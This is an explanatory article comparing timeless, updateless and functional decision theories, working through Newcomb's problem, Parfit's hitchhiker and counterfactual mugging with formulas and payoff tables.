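# Differences among timeless, updateless and functional decision theories

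## The theories and the three choices that separate them

Timeless decision theory (TDT), updateless decision theory (UDT) and functional decision theory (FDT) are closely related accounts of how a rational agent should choose. Eliezer Yudkowsky, of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), outlined TDT in 2009 in *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, a post on the forum LessWrong, and set it out at length in 2010. Wei Dai proposed UDT on LessWrong in August 2009, in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, and revised it in February 2010. The two versions are called UDT 1.0 and UDT 1.1. In 2017 Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, also of MIRI, published FDT in *Functional Decision Theory*. All three theories are attempts to improve on causal decision theory (CDT) and evidential decision theory (EDT), the two that most philosophers choose between.

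### Expected utility and Newcomb's problem

A utility is a number that measures how much an agent values an outcome. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Causal Decision Theory* defines the expected utility of an act as the average of the utilities of its possible outcomes, weighted by their probabilities. A rational agent takes the act with the highest expected utility.

The probabilities have to depend on the act. The Encyclopedia's example is a student who reasons that studying is wasted effort if he is going to pass, and wasted effort if he is going to fail, so he may as well not study. He has forgotten that studying makes passing more likely. The formula therefore needs the probability of each outcome if the agent performs the act:

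EU(a) = Σⱼ P(oⱼ if a) × U(oⱼ)

Here a is an act, o₁, o₂ and so on are the possible outcomes, U gives their utilities, and Σ is a sum over them. Followers of every theory discussed here accept this formula, but they disagree about how to interpret the word "if".

A follower of EDT reads the probability of an outcome given an act a as an ordinary conditional probability, which is how likely the outcome is given the news that she did a. A follower of CDT reads it as a question about effects, so she changes the act, lets its consequences follow, and leaves everything else as it was. The two readings usually agree. Studying, for example, is both a cause of passing and a sign of it. Yudkowsky and Soares give a small case where the readings differ. An agent can pick up a $1 bill or a $100 bill, but not both. On the EDT reading, the news that a sensible agent took the $1 suggests she had a good reason,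 perhaps a stranger nearby buying $1 bills for $1,000. On the CDT reading, if an agent who in fact takes the $100 had taken the $1 instead, she would just have $99 less.

Newcomb's problem turns this gap into a serious disagreement. The physicist William Newcomb devised it, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969. An agent faces a transparent box that holds $1,000 and an opaque box. She may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or both ("two-boxing"). A predictor who is right 99% of the time has already put $1,000,000 in the opaque box if the prediction was one-boxing, or nothing if it was two-boxing, and has since left.

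| | Prediction: one-boxing | Prediction: two-boxing |
|---|---|---|
| Take the opaque box only | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Utility here is measured in dollars. For a follower of EDT, one-boxing is strong evidence that the box is full, so it is worth 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000. Two-boxing is worth 0.01 × $1,001,000 + 0.99 × $1,000 = $11,000, so she takes one box. A follower of CDT assigns some probability p to the box being full, and nothing she does now can change p. One-boxing is then worth p × $1,000,000, and two-boxing is worth $1,000 more whatever p is, so she takes both boxes. Because the predictor could foresee this, she usually leaves with $1,000.

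One-boxers argue that they end up with more money. Causal decision theorists answer that the problem rewards irrationality. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some add that it may be rational to cultivate a disposition to one-box beforehand, even though one-boxing itself is irrational. The smoking lesion is a hard case for EDT. In this imaginary world, smoking is harmless, but a lesion causes both a love of smoking and a fatal cancer. A follower of EDT in its simple form abstains from smoking because smoking would be evidence of having the lesion, even though abstaining does nothing to prevent the cancer.

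Yudkowsky and Soares want an agent who one-boxes and smokes. The philosophers Allan Gibbard and William Harper argued in 1978 that no rational agent could consistently do both, because in each problem the large prize depends on something already settled. Yudkowsky and Soares reply that the predictor builds a model of the agent to work out what she will do, so the prediction depends on her choice, unlike the lesion's tendency to cause cancer.

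### Choosing the output of an algorithm

Suppose someone installs the same deterministic program on two computers in separate rooms and gives both the same input. No signal passes between the rooms. Each copy must print "cooperate" or "defect", and its goal is to win as much money as possible for its own machine. If both cooperate, each wins $1,000,000. If both defect, each wins $1,000. If they differ, the defector wins $1,001,000 and the other wins nothing.

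CDT favours defecting here because, with the other machine's output held fixed, defecting gains an extra $1,000 whatever that output is. But the two machines cannot print different words unless there is a malfunction. Someone deciding what the program prints, rather than what one machine prints, has only two results to compare, $1,000,000 each and $1,000 each. Soares and Fallenstein (2014) make the same point in *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, using a prisoner's dilemma between identical deterministic agents. They argue that identical algorithms produce identical outputs, and that an agent should respect that when working out the consequences of a choice.

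TDT, UDT and FDT all build on this idea. Arbital's *Logical decision theories*, a reference page on the family, states it as "Decide as though you determine the logical output of your decision algorithm." Each run, copy or simulation of the algorithm is an *instance* of it, and the agent chooses for all instances that receive the same input.

The predictor in Newcomb's problem can use a good enough model of the agent's program instead of running it. Yudkowsky and Soares compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe. If one shows 7336 for 6288 + 1048, the other almost certainly will too, even if they differ in design and neither influences the other. A small chance of error weakens this connection but doesn't remove it. But if both calculators happen to be pink, their colours aren't connected, and painting one green would leave the other pink. Like the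 colour, the lesion doesn't depend on the output of the agent's algorithm. When she supposes a different output, the prediction changes but her chance of cancer doesn't. So she one-boxes, for an expected $990,000 rather than $11,000, and she smokes.

This kind of supposition is called a *logical counterfactual*. One supposes that a fixed algorithm returned a certain output, which may not be the output it in fact returns. This is stranger than supposing that a coin had landed the other way up, because a program that prints "cooperate" on a given input does so necessarily. Its printing "defect" on that input is as impossible as 6288 + 1048 equaling 7000. The agent still needs such suppositions, because she has to compare outputs in order to choose, and all but one of them are impossible.

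None of these sources gives a full theory of how to work out what depends on an algorithm's output. Soares and Fallenstein knew of no satisfactory formalisation. Yudkowsky and Soares called discovering this from observation perhaps the largest open problem for FDT, and MacDermott, Everitt and Belardinelli still listed it as a gap six years later in *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023). In defence, Yudkowsky and Soares argue that mathematicians already do something similar when they reason fluently about what would follow if an unproved conjecture were false, although either the conjecture or its negation is probably contradictory. The difficulty rarely arises in the test problems, because whoever sets them stipulates what depends on the algorithm.

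### Acts or policies, updating or not, and which "if"

Theories that agree that an agent chooses an algorithm's output can still differ in other ways. *Comparison of decision theories (with a focus on logical-counterfactual decision theories)*, by the LessWrong writer riceissa (2019), sorts these differences most clearly. It separates the theories by what kind of option the agent compares, whether she updates on what she has observed, and which sense of "if" she uses when she considers what would happen if she chose each option.

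An agent can compare single acts given the observation she has received, or she can compare *policies*, each of which assigns an act to every possible observation. For example, someone might see each morning whether it is raining or dry, then take an umbrella or leave it at home. With two observations and two acts, she has 2 × 2 = 4 possible policies. Suppose it rains on 30% of mornings, and a walk is worth 8 with the umbrella in any weather, 10 without it when it is dry, and 0 without it in the rain.

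| Policy | If it is raining | If it is dry | Expected utility before looking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always take it | take | take | 8.0 |
| Take it only in rain | take | leave | 9.4 |
| Take it only when dry | leave | take | 5.6 |
| Never take it | leave | leave | 7.0 |

An agent who selects policies finds the best row, then looks out of the window and takes the action that row lists for the weather she sees. McAllister (2011) points out in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory* that the search for the best row does not depend on what she sees, so an agent who remembers the result never has to search again.

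Whether the agent updates is a separate choice. An *updateful* agent conditions on her observation, discarding every possibility in which she would have seen something else, and then computes expected utility from what is left. An *updateless* agent computes it from the prior, the probabilities she held before looking. riceissa compares updatelessness to John Rawls's veil of ignorance, behind which people choose their society's principles without knowing who in it they will be.

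An updateless agent can still base her act on the weather. If she compares single acts, she considers what would follow from taking the umbrella when it rains, but weighs the outcomes by their prior probabilities. Taking it in rain then beats leaving it by 0.3 × 8 = 2.4, whatever she does on dry mornings. An updateful agent who has seen the rain puts the difference at 8. Both agents take the umbrella in rain, and the best policy in the table includes the same act. Soares and Fallenstein say that such agreement is usual. It depends on there being no link between how a dry morning turns out and what she would have done on a wet one. A predictor or a second instance of her algorithm can create that link.

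Soares and Fallenstein, and Arbital, use "updateless" for theories that select policies, and MacDermott and colleagues also include the choice of a whole decision rule in their definition. They say it is hard to construct a sensible problem in which an agent that has already updated gains anything by comparing policies instead of acts. But UDT 1.0 is updateless and compares acts, so this usage obscures how it differs from UDT 1.1. To preserve the distinction, one has to follow riceissa and treat whether an agent updates and whether it compares acts or policies as separate questions.

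The remaining choice is how to interpret the "if". EDT conditions on the act. CDT usually formalizes the "if" with the computer scientist Judea Pearl's *do* operator, which works on a graph whose arrows run from causes to effects. The operator sets the act's variable directly, recomputes everything downstream and leaves the rest unchanged. In Newcomb's problem no arrow runs from the act to the prediction, so setting the act does not change the prediction. A graph for the logical "if" adds a variable for the output of the agent's algorithm, with arrows to both the act and the prediction, so setting that variable changes both.

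MacDermott and colleagues explain the contrast using two agents that share source code. On the physical reading, intervening on one agent's policy changes what the code compiled into on that agent's machine, while on the logical reading it changes how the code compiles everywhere. They also show that an updateless version of CDT still defects against its twin, so being updateless is no substitute for the logical "if".

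However, "logical" covers two styles of reasoning. Abram Demski, a MIRI researcher, commented on riceissa's comparison that whether the supposition concerns a logical fact is a separate question from whether the agent then reasons causally or evidentially. Scott Garrabrant, also of MIRI, drew the same distinction in a 2021 conversation that Rob Bensinger posted as *MIRI/OP exchange about decision theory*. Dai replied to riceissa's post that UDT originally meant evidential conditioning, applied to a probability distribution that is uncertain about logical facts, and that this still seemed the simpler and more elegant approach. Yudkowsky and Soares present FDT with interventions on a graph, as in CDT, and LessWrong's reference page *Updateless Decision Theory* describes TDT as closer to CDT too.

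### The general formula

All three choices have a place in one formula, which riceissa gives in roughly this shape:

argmax over options of Σⱼ U(oⱼ) × P(oⱼ | observation, supposition)

"Argmax" picks out the option for which the sum that follows is largest. The kind of option goes underneath it, either acts a or policies π. The observation term, OBS = x, is present if the agent is updateful and missing if she is updateless. The supposition is the "if". The two older theories, both of them act-based and updateful, come out as:

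EDT: argmax over a of Σⱼ U(oⱼ) × P(oⱼ | OBS = x, ACT = a)

CDT: argmax over a of Σⱼ U(oⱼ) × P(oⱼ | OBS = x, do(ACT = a))

For a logical "if", the last term becomes "the algorithm, given x, returns a". Deleting OBS = x then makes the rule updateless, and x remains only in the supposition, where it specifies the input for which the algorithm is supposed to return a. To select policies, the agent replaces a with π, supposes that the algorithm implements π, and then applies the best-scoring policy to x. In Newcomb's problem the agent observes nothing relevant before choosing, so only the choice of "if" affects the decision, and TDT, UDT and FDT recommend the same action.

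The table below follows riceissa's classification of the theories. FDT has a double entry because Yudkowsky and Soares give a formula that ranges over acts but state a preference for policies in a footnote to the same paper.

| Theory | Date | Options compared | Updates on the observation? | Kind of "if" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TDT | 2009–2010 | Acts | Yes | Logical, causal in style |
| UDT 1.0 | August 2009 | Acts | No | Logical, evidential in style |
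| UDT 1.1 | February 2010 | Policies | No | Logical, evidential in style |
| FDT | 2017 | Acts as printed, policies as preferred | No | Logical, causal in style |

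## 2009: timeless decision theory chooses an output after updating

TDT is the oldest theory in the table, but Yudkowsky was slow to write it down. He outlined it in August 2009, only after Dai asked why he had not said earlier that it was mainly about logical uncertainty, which is uncertainty about what a known computation will return. His reply, *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, listed starting ideas from which a well-read person could rebuild the theory. *Timeless Decision Theory* (Yudkowsky, 2010) is far longer, and much of it explains why anyone should want such a theory. It does not include the formal algorithm, which Yudkowsky put off because he wanted to add further steps to it.

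Readers who want to know exactly what TDT recommends therefore have to combine the 2009 outline, the 2010 arguments, and later writers' formulas. These sources mostly agree, but they are unclear about what happens when the agent updates.

### A variable for the output

Yudkowsky starts from causal graphs of the kind CDT uses and argues that they leave something out. Suppose one calculator in Mongolia and another on Neptune are both about to multiply 678 by 987. You have inspected both, transistor by transistor, and are sure they work. You haven't done the multiplication, but someone reliable has told you the answer is either 669186 or 669168, and you think each is equally likely.

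Once you know the full physical state of both machines, an ordinary causal graph treats their displays as independent, because nothing physical is left that could link them. The chance that both show 669186 would then be 0.5 × 0.5 = 25%, when it should be 50% because the machines can't disagree. Someone who trusted the graph would also see a 25% chance that the machine in Mongolia shows 669186 while the one on Neptune shows 669168. They would pay 10 cents for a ticket worth $100 if that happened, which Yudkowsky points out nobody sensible would do.

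To fix this, he adds a variable for the result of the multiplication itself, with an arrow to each display. Uncertainty about this result behaves like uncertainty about a common cause of the displays, though he doesn't mean that the result physically affects them. TDT treats the agent's own decision the same way, so its graph of Newcomb's problem has an extra variable for the output of her algorithm.

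A computation here is an algorithm with its inputs filled in. For example, the algorithm "multiply by 987" can return many numbers, but filling in 678 gives the computation "multiply 678 by 987", which can return only one. A TDT agent chooses what her algorithm returns on the particular input she has received.

### The rule

riceissa gives the rule in the notation of Daniel Hintze's 2014 paper *Problem Class Dominance in Predictive Dilemmas*. With some of the symbols turned into words, it is:

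TDT(s) = argmax over a of Σᵢ U(Oᵢ) × P(if TDT(s) were a, then Oᵢ | s)

This is the general formula with single acts as the options and a logical counterfactual as the "if". Inside the supposition, the agent's sense data, s, only specify the input. They also appear after the bar as evidence, which makes TDT updateful.

In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory*, Yudkowsky's own formula conditions on "rest of universe". In his verbal summary, the agent should condition on the known initial conditions of her decision computation, then compute counterfactuals by "surgery" on the variable for its output. The surgery is Pearl's *do* operator, applied to the output instead of the act.

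Timeless decision theory takes in the evidence first and then makes the change, which can overwrite some of the evidence. Pearl handles counterfactuals about ordinary events in the same order. Suppose your lawn is wet and you wonder whether it would be wet if the sprinkler had been off. You first use the wet lawn to work out whether it probably rained. Then you switch the sprinkler off in your model and see whether the lawn would still be wet, rather than assuming it would be because you can see that it is.

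### Parfit's hitchhiker

The philosopher Derek Parfit described a case in which this order determines the answer. A woman's car breaks down in the desert at midnight, and the only person around is a passing driver. She can promise him a reward, but she can't pay until she gets home, and she can't lie convincingly. In Yudkowsky's version, the driver is selfish and drives her home only if he expects her to pay.

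Suppose the hitchhiker values her life at $1,000,000, the fare is $1,000, and the driver predicts her perfectly. He has brought her to the city, and she can now pay him or walk away.

Once in the city, a follower of CDT refuses to pay, because she is already safe and paying would cost her $1,000 for nothing. A follower of EDT also refuses, because once she knows she is in the city, refusing is no evidence that she died in the desert. But the driver can foresee this reasoning, so he leaves both agents in the desert.

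A TDT agent reasons as follows:

1. She conditions on being in the city. From this she learns, for example, that a driver came past and that his car worked.
2. She supposes that her algorithm, given the input "safe in the city", returns "refuse".
3. She recomputes everything downstream of that output. The driver's prediction is downstream, so it becomes "refuse". He drives off without her, and she ends up with $0.
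4. She repeats the calculation for "pay". The driver predicts that she will pay and takes her home, and she ends up with $1,000,000 − $1,000 = $999,000.

| Output for "safe in the city" | Value if she holds her arrival fixed | Value if she recomputes the prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Pay | $999,000 | $999,000 |
| Refuse | $1,000,000 | $0 |

She uses the right-hand column, so she pays.

Step 3 is strange because it gives her a history in which she is not in the city, although she can see that she is. TDT permits this because her arrival resulted from the prediction, which depended on her output. The driver can still make his prediction in that history, because he is predicting what her algorithm would return if it received the input "safe in the city", whether or not it ever does. If she held her arrival fixed, as a later variant called updateful FDT does, refusing to pay would look $1,000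 better.

Assuming that the driver predicts perfectly keeps the example simple. If he were fallible, getting a ride would also be evidence about whether he had made a mistake, and she would have to account for that in step 3. Being someone who pays can still be better, even if he predicts only slightly better than chance. Suppose he is right with probability q about both payers and refusers. Judged from the desert, being a payer is worth q × $999,000 and being a refuser is worth (1 − q) × $1,000,000, so payers do better when q is above about 50.03%.

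Yudkowsky makes a similar point about blushes and stutters. If the way other people treat an agent depends even slightly on what she is disposed to do, CDT gets her expected utility slightly wrong, though often not by enough to change what she does.

### Whether the agent updates first

The sources agree that TDT pays the driver in Parfit's hitchhiker. riceissa classifies it that way, and in 2009 Yudkowsky listed the hitchhiker among the problems TDT solved. The sources are less clear about how this fits with updating. According to the Alignment Forum's page on TDT, an agent updates on her observations before calculating expected utility, and so considers consequences only in the "current branch", but the same page counts Parfit's hitchhiker among TDT's successes.

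These two claims are consistent only if the things that don't depend on the agent's output, such as the weather, determine the current branch, while the things that do depend on her output can still change. If the branch contained only histories in which she reaches the city, she would lose nothing in any of them by refusing, so she would refuse.

The 2010 paper doesn't settle the matter. In Yudkowsky's informal procedure, the agent asks how good the universe would be if her computation returned each possible output, then returns the best one. The procedure has no separate step for updating on an observation. Yudkowsky also uses the hitchhiker to argue that dispositions matter, but he doesn't work through the case as an example of TDT.

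Yudkowsky came closer to an answer in a LessWrong discussion about agents who have already observed something that their decision helped to determine. Suppose that whether a box is full depends on the agent's output and on some unrelated mathematical fact. The agent sees that the box is full, then supposes that her output is different. Under that supposition, either the state of the box or the mathematical fact must change. Yudkowsky proposed that the box should change while the mathematical fact stays fixed. This is what happens in step 3 of the hitchhiker's reasoning, where her arrival in the city changes along with the prediction. However, he was thinking aloud and conceded that the proposal looked a bit ad hoc, so it is good evidence of how he wanted TDT to work but not a finished rule.

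### Why a coin toss stays fixed

The same procedure does not change anything that isn't downstream of the algorithm. Yudkowsky illustrates this with Newcomb's Soda. Researchers randomly give half the subjects one soda and half another. The "chocolate soda" causes an unconscious desire for chocolate ice cream, and the "vanilla soda" causes one for vanilla. Each subject then picks an ice cream. Later, everyone who drank the chocolate soda receives $1,000,000, and those who eat vanilla ice cream receive an extra $1,000. Among earlier subjects, 90% of those who chose chocolate ice cream had drunk the chocolate soda, and 90% of those who chose vanilla had drunk the vanilla soda.

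A follower of EDT eats chocolate, because for her choosing chocolate is worth 0.9 × $1,000,000 = $900,000 and choosing vanilla is worth 0.1 × $1,000,000 + $1,000 = $101,000. A TDT agent supposes different outputs of her algorithm, but no arrow runs from that output to the random assignment of sodas, so the chance that she drank the chocolate soda remains 50% in each case. She eats vanilla, because it is worth $501,000 and chocolate is worth $500,000.

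A coin toss, like the assignment of sodas, does not depend on the agent's algorithm. If a TDT agent sees that a coin has landed tails, she conditions on that and gives tails a probability of 1. Unlike the driver's prediction, the coin stays the same whatever output she then supposes. She therefore ignores everything that would have happened after heads, even if it would have depended on what she does after tails. This is why a TDT agent refuses to pay in counterfactual mugging, a coin-toss problem in which a UDT agent pays.

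### The problems TDT was meant to handle

Yudkowsky accepts that some problems reward irrationality, which is what causal decision theorists say about Newcomb's problem. In one of his examples, a superintelligence that can monitor an agent's thoughts threatens to kill her daughter unless she picks between two boxes by alphabetical order, without considering the consequences. Doing badly here is not a sign of irrationality, because the superintelligence cares about how the agent thinks, not which box she takes. By contrast, Yudkowsky describes Newcomb's predictor as caring only about which boxes she takes.

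He calls a problem *action-determined* if its outcome depends on nothing about the agent except acts she has already performed. He calls it *decision-determined* if the outcome can also depend on what sort of choice she makes in a decision she faces at some point, even before she makes that choice. The outcome still can't depend on her genes, her name or the algorithm behind the choice.

Newcomb's problem is decision-determined but not action-determined, because the agent's choice matters both when the predictor fills the box and when she takes it. Yudkowsky argues that no theory can beat CDT on action-determined problems. He wants TDT to do equally well on the wider class of decision-determined problems, provided the agent knows how the problem works.

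His standard for doing well is *reflective consistency*, which means that an agent does not wish she had a different decision algorithm. CDT fails this standard in Newcomb's problem. A CDT agent who expects to face the problem tomorrow and can rewrite her own code today will rewrite herself to take only one box, because doing so would cause the predictor to put $1,000,000 in that box.

The philosopher James Joyce had replied to this kind of argument in 1999. His character Rachel takes the extra $1,000 and admits she wishes she were the type who refuses it. But she says she only envies the options such people have, and that taking the money was still rational given her own. Yudkowsky answers that Rachel has nothing to envy except the choice itself, since anyone who takes one box gets the million, whatever their reasons. This probably won't persuade a causal decision theorist, who can say that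 Rachel's type is as fixed as her genes by the time she chooses. Yudkowsky accepts that he hasn't shown CDT to be irrational, only that many of its followers would want to replace it.

He also makes an argument about prediction. Suppose the opaque box was full in 63 of the last 100 games, and a follower of CDT named Bob puts his chance of finding it full at 63% whatever he does. Bob is offered a third button, which takes both boxes and places a $100 bet that pays $500 if the opaque box is full. He expects 0.63 × $500 = $315 from the bet, so he presses the button. He then almost certainly loses his $100, because people who take both boxes find the opaque one empty.

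Yudkowsky notes that Bob can avoid this by predicting his own choice first. But if Bob then tries taking one box out of curiosity, he has to revise his prediction about what is in it. A TDT agent can use the same graph for herself as for everyone else.

Parfit's hitchhiker doesn't fit neatly into the class of decision-determined problems. Strictly, the outcome of such a problem can depend only on decisions that the agent definitely faces, and a hitchhiker who would refuse to pay never reaches the city, where she would face the decision. Yudkowsky raises a different difficulty: a real driver responds to more than the decision, because some people blush more easily than others and some wrongly believe that they would pay. He calls the real-life case "decision-contaminated", but would count it as fair if the driver were an ideal predictor.

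Arbital's *Updateless decision theories* defines the fair problems for an updateful TDT more simply, as those in which the agent's payoff depends only on how she behaves given the inputs she actually receives. This includes the case of the hitchhiker in the city, because she has received the input "safe in the city" and her payoff depends on how she responds to it. The definition would exclude, for example, a problem in which someone paid the agent on dry mornings according to whether she would have taken an umbrella in the rain.

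### What Yudkowsky could not solve

Yudkowsky acknowledged gaps in the theory from the start. LessWrong's reference page *timeless decision theory* lists his 20 July 2009 post "Timeless Decision Theory: Problems I Can't Solve". One difficulty was counterfactual mugging, because he had no general theory that recommended paying. In *Ingredients of Timeless Decision Theory* he wrote that Dai and Vladimir Nesov might have used UDT to solve one of his open problems.

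Two more came up in the comments on that post, where someone proposed a game in which TDT appears to lose. Two AIs that run TDT are about to play a one-shot prisoner's dilemma, and you submit a third AI, whose source code they can read. Each of the two is equally likely to play the other or yours. If both players cooperate, each gets 5. If both defect, each gets 1. If only one defects, the defector gets 6 and the other gets 0.

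Suppose you submit an AI that runs CDT, which will defect. Each TDT player knows that the other TDT player will make the same choice it does. Cooperating is therefore worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, and defecting is worth 1. Both TDT players cooperate, and your AI gets 6. If you had submitted a TDT player, everyone would have cooperated and your AI would have got 5. Even a follower of TDT would rather submit the CDT player, so TDT does not seem to be reflectively consistent.

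Yudkowsky replied that the game is probably outside the class of problems TDT was designed for. The TDT players respond to how your AI's decision depends on theirs, not simply to what it does, so different algorithms face different payoffs. He had already listed this as an open problem.

He also pointed out that the TDT players might adopt a policy of defecting whenever someone submits a CDT player, to encourage people to submit TDT players instead. It is then unclear whether you should treat their policy as given when you choose which player to submit, or they should treat your choice as given. Yudkowsky called this the problem of "who acts first" in timeless negotiations, which was also unsolved.

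Without a full theory of logical counterfactuals, Yudkowsky also had no general method for drawing the graphs when one computation depends on another, correlates with it imperfectly, or reasons about it without simulating it. For a fallible predictor, he suggested an arrow from the agent's computation to the prediction, with some probability of error. He called his reasoning for this "somewhat ad-hoc" and doubted that such graphs were the right tool for uncertainty about mathematics. In the 2009 outline, he still considered TDT an improvement on CDT, which he thought took its counterfactuals as given.

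## August 2009: updateless decision theory stops updating

In July 2009 Yudkowsky wanted to handle counterfactual mugging by deciding as if he had not seen how the coin landed, then carrying out that decision even though he had seen it. He had no general algorithm for this. Dai supplied one a few weeks later in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, the post that introduced UDT 1.0.

### Choosing what a program returns

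Dai asks the reader to take the place of an AI's decision algorithm. The algorithm has access to its own source code, S, and to a string of bits, X, which holds all its memories and sensory data. It has to choose an output string, Y. "Run S" doesn't answer the question, because the question is what S should be.

So the agent asks what would follow if S, given X, returned Y instead of some other string. Dai starts with the most direct consequences and works outwards:

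1. Any program that calls S with the input X receives Y. If the agent knows what that program does next, she can trace the effects.
2. Other programs may call a different subroutine that always gives the same output as S, or perhaps only the first bit of it. Her choice affects these programs too.
3. She can treat the physical universe as a program with S running somewhere inside it. Physical consequences then become consequences for how that program runs.
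4. She doesn't know which program describes her universe, so she needs preferences about a whole list of them, P₁, P₂ and so on. These are her *world programs*.

An execution history, Eᵢ, is a record of everything that happens when program Pᵢ runs. The agent's utility function scores a list of histories, one for each program. If she cares about each world independently of the others, the function reduces to a weight for each program and a utility for each of that program's possible histories.

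She usually can't work out exactly how every program would run, so Dai gives her a "mathematical intuition", a subroutine that takes a possible output and returns probabilities for the execution histories. When she receives X, she uses the subroutine to find the expected utility of each possible output, and returns the one with the highest.

Dai did not know how to build this subroutine, because nobody had a systematic way to handle uncertainty about mathematics. Dai also did not know how to translate preferences about physical things into preferences about programs. Even expected utility was a placeholder until someone found out whether it suits mathematical uncertainty.

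The design looks less odd given that it came from Dai's thinking about the physicist Max Tegmark's hypothesis that every mathematical structure exists physically. If that is true, Dai reasoned, a choice can have only logical consequences.

### Why the observation is not evidence

McAllister writes the rule as:

EU_X(Y) = Σ_E M(X, Y, E) × U(E)

Here E is a list of execution histories, one per world program, and U(E) is its utility. M, the mathematical intuition, gives the probability that the programs would run as E describes if the algorithm returned Y on input X. For each pair of X and Y, these probabilities add up to 1.

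In this formula, the observation X only specifies which input the supposition is about. No step discards the worlds where she would not have received X. The weights of the worlds are part of U, and X doesn't appear in U, so nothing she observes can change those weights.

Someone could instead describe a coin toss inside a single program and let M assign its probabilities. X would still not count as evidence, because M gives the probability of a history *if* the algorithm were to return Y on X, not the history's probability *given that* the algorithm has received X.

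An agent like this can still ignore most of what might have happened. If a program never calls S with X, and nothing in it depends on what S would return for X, the program adds the same amount to the score of every output. The agent can therefore leave that program out of the comparison without treating it as impossible. Dai used an example of drawing balls from an urn to show that the rule can reproduce ordinary Bayesian reasoning when appropriate.

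The rule scores outputs for one input at a time. Dai later found a fault in this, and UDT 1.1 changed it. But the rule already differs from TDT when a world in which the agent never receives X depends on what she would do if she received it.

### Counterfactual mugging

Nesov (2009) describes such a case in *Counterfactual Mugging*. Omega, a predictor known to be honest, tells an agent that it tossed a fair coin and the coin landed tails, then asks her for $100. If the coin had landed heads, Omega would have given her $10,000, but only if it predicted that she would pay after tails. She first hears about the arrangement when Omega asks for the money. Nesov designed the problem to show where deciding without updating does well.

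Dai models the problem as a short program that starts the agent with a balance of $100. His program has Omega ask for money after heads, so the table swaps heads and tails to match Nesov's version.

| Coin | What the program does | Final balance if S returns "pay" on "tails" | Final balance if S returns "refuse" on "tails" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tails | Calls S with the input "tails" and subtracts $100 if it returns "pay" | $0 | $100 |
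| Heads | Predicts what S would return on "tails" and adds $10,000 if the prediction is "pay" | $10,100 | $100 |
| Average | | $5,050 | $100 |

If Omega predicts perfectly, M gives a probability of 1 to the balances in the "pay" column when the agent supposes that she pays, and to those in the "refuse" column when she supposes that she refuses. The coin gives each row a weight of 0.5. The scores are therefore:

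EU_tails(pay) = 0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050

EU_tails(refuse) = 0.5 × $100 + 0.5 × $100 = $100

She pays even though she has seen tails. Omega can be an imperfect predictor, since Dai requires only that paying make a prediction of "pay" sufficiently more likely. With these amounts, the break-even increase is one percentage point, at which the expected gain (0.5 × 0.01 × $10,000) and the expected cost (0.5 × $100) are both $50.

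A TDT agent first updates on the coin having landed tails, and no output she then considers can change that. She compares $0 for paying with $100 for refusing, and refuses. In Parfit's hitchhiker, if she supposes that she refuses, she must also suppose that she is still in the desert, but here her situation stays the same and she keeps the $100.

The problem can be posed without a superhuman predictor. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives an equivalent card game in which Alice draws a High or Low card at random and may show it to another player, Bob. Bob then states his probability p that the card is High, and Alice loses p² dollars. If she shows a Low card, Bob says 0 and she loses nothing. But if she always shows Low cards, Bob can tell that a hidden card is High, so she loses $1 whenever she draws a High card, or $0.50 per game on average. If she never shows her card, Bob says 0.5 and she loses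 $0.25 every game.

Once Alice has seen that her card is Low, hiding it costs her 25 cents and gains her nothing in this round, just as paying Omega costs $100. An updateful Alice therefore shows a Low card, so when she hides a card, she reveals that it is High. An updateless Alice can keep a High card secret because she hides Low cards too.

### The case for refusing

Nesov rules out the usual reasons to pay. The agent will never meet Omega again, so she can't be building a reputation. Nothing else in the world will change if she pays. The coin is deterministic, so even if quantum physics implies many parallel worlds, it landed heads in almost none of them. She knows for certain that paying leaves her $100 poorer.

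One commenter on Nesov's post offered an everyday version. While you are out, a friend spends $100 on your behalf on one of the last two tickets in a lottery with a $10,000 prize. The ticket loses, and he asks you to pay him back. Several people thought you should. Others pointed out that you have a friendship to maintain and might want him to do the same again, reasons that don't apply to Omega.

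An agent who refuses can accept that she would have missed out on $10,000 if the coin had landed heads, but she considers this irrelevant because it landed tails. She can even borrow Yudkowsky's argument for one-boxing, that rational agents should win, whatever style of reasoning that takes. One-boxers leave Newcomb's problem richer than two-boxers, but so do refusers compared with payers among people whose coin has landed tails.

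### Two replies, and what they take for granted

The first reply appeals to the expected gain before the toss, when being someone who pays is worth $4,950 more than being someone who refuses. A commenter on *Counterfactual Mugging* imagined that the coin had landed heads and Omega had said, "I would have given you $10,000, but you would have refused to pay." You would then wish you were the kind of person who pays. Because heads and tails were equally likely, you should want to be that kind of person, which means paying when the coin lands tails.

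The dispute is about whether an agent who has seen how the coin landed should still judge her act by the probabilities she held beforehand, not about the arithmetic. This reply depends on the unargued assumption that she should.

It also depends on those earlier probabilities. Another commenter imagined a second predictor, "No-mega", who gives $10,000 to people who would have refused Omega. Suppose the agent initially has a probability p of meeting No-mega and otherwise meets Omega. Before she meets either, the expected value of paying is (1 − p) × $4,950 and that of refusing is p × $10,000, so paying is better only if p is below about 33%. An updateless agent doesn't reduce p to 0 when Omega appears, so she needs sensible prior probabilities for every such predictor, including ones she will never meet. *Embedded Agency* makes the related point that UDT makes sense only if the agent's earlier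 self can foresee all possible situations.

The second reply is that the agent would have bound herself to pay if she had been able to. Nesov suggests that she could have signed a contract with a third party under which she loses $1,000 if she refuses Omega. Paying after tails would then cost her less than refusing. But she hears about the game too late to sign anything, so the reply also depends on the claim that she should keep an agreement she would have made but never did.

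This gap is smaller for someone who designs an AI, because the designer can decide what it will do before any coin is tossed. In the comments on *Towards a New Decision Theory*, Dai considered an AI that works out what its creator would have written in a giant lookup table listing the best output for every possible input. A creator who expects to profit from the entry "pay" would include it, so the AI pays.

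A commenter then asked about a creator who follows CDT and writes the code after Omega has made its prediction. This creator reasons that the entry "pay" can't affect the prediction and will lose $100 if the coin lands tails, so she writes "refuse". Dai agreed that this AI would refuse. Yudkowsky made a similar point about a CDT agent that rewrites itself at 7 a.m. It would adopt TDT for predictors who look at its code after 7 a.m., but not for those who looked earlier.

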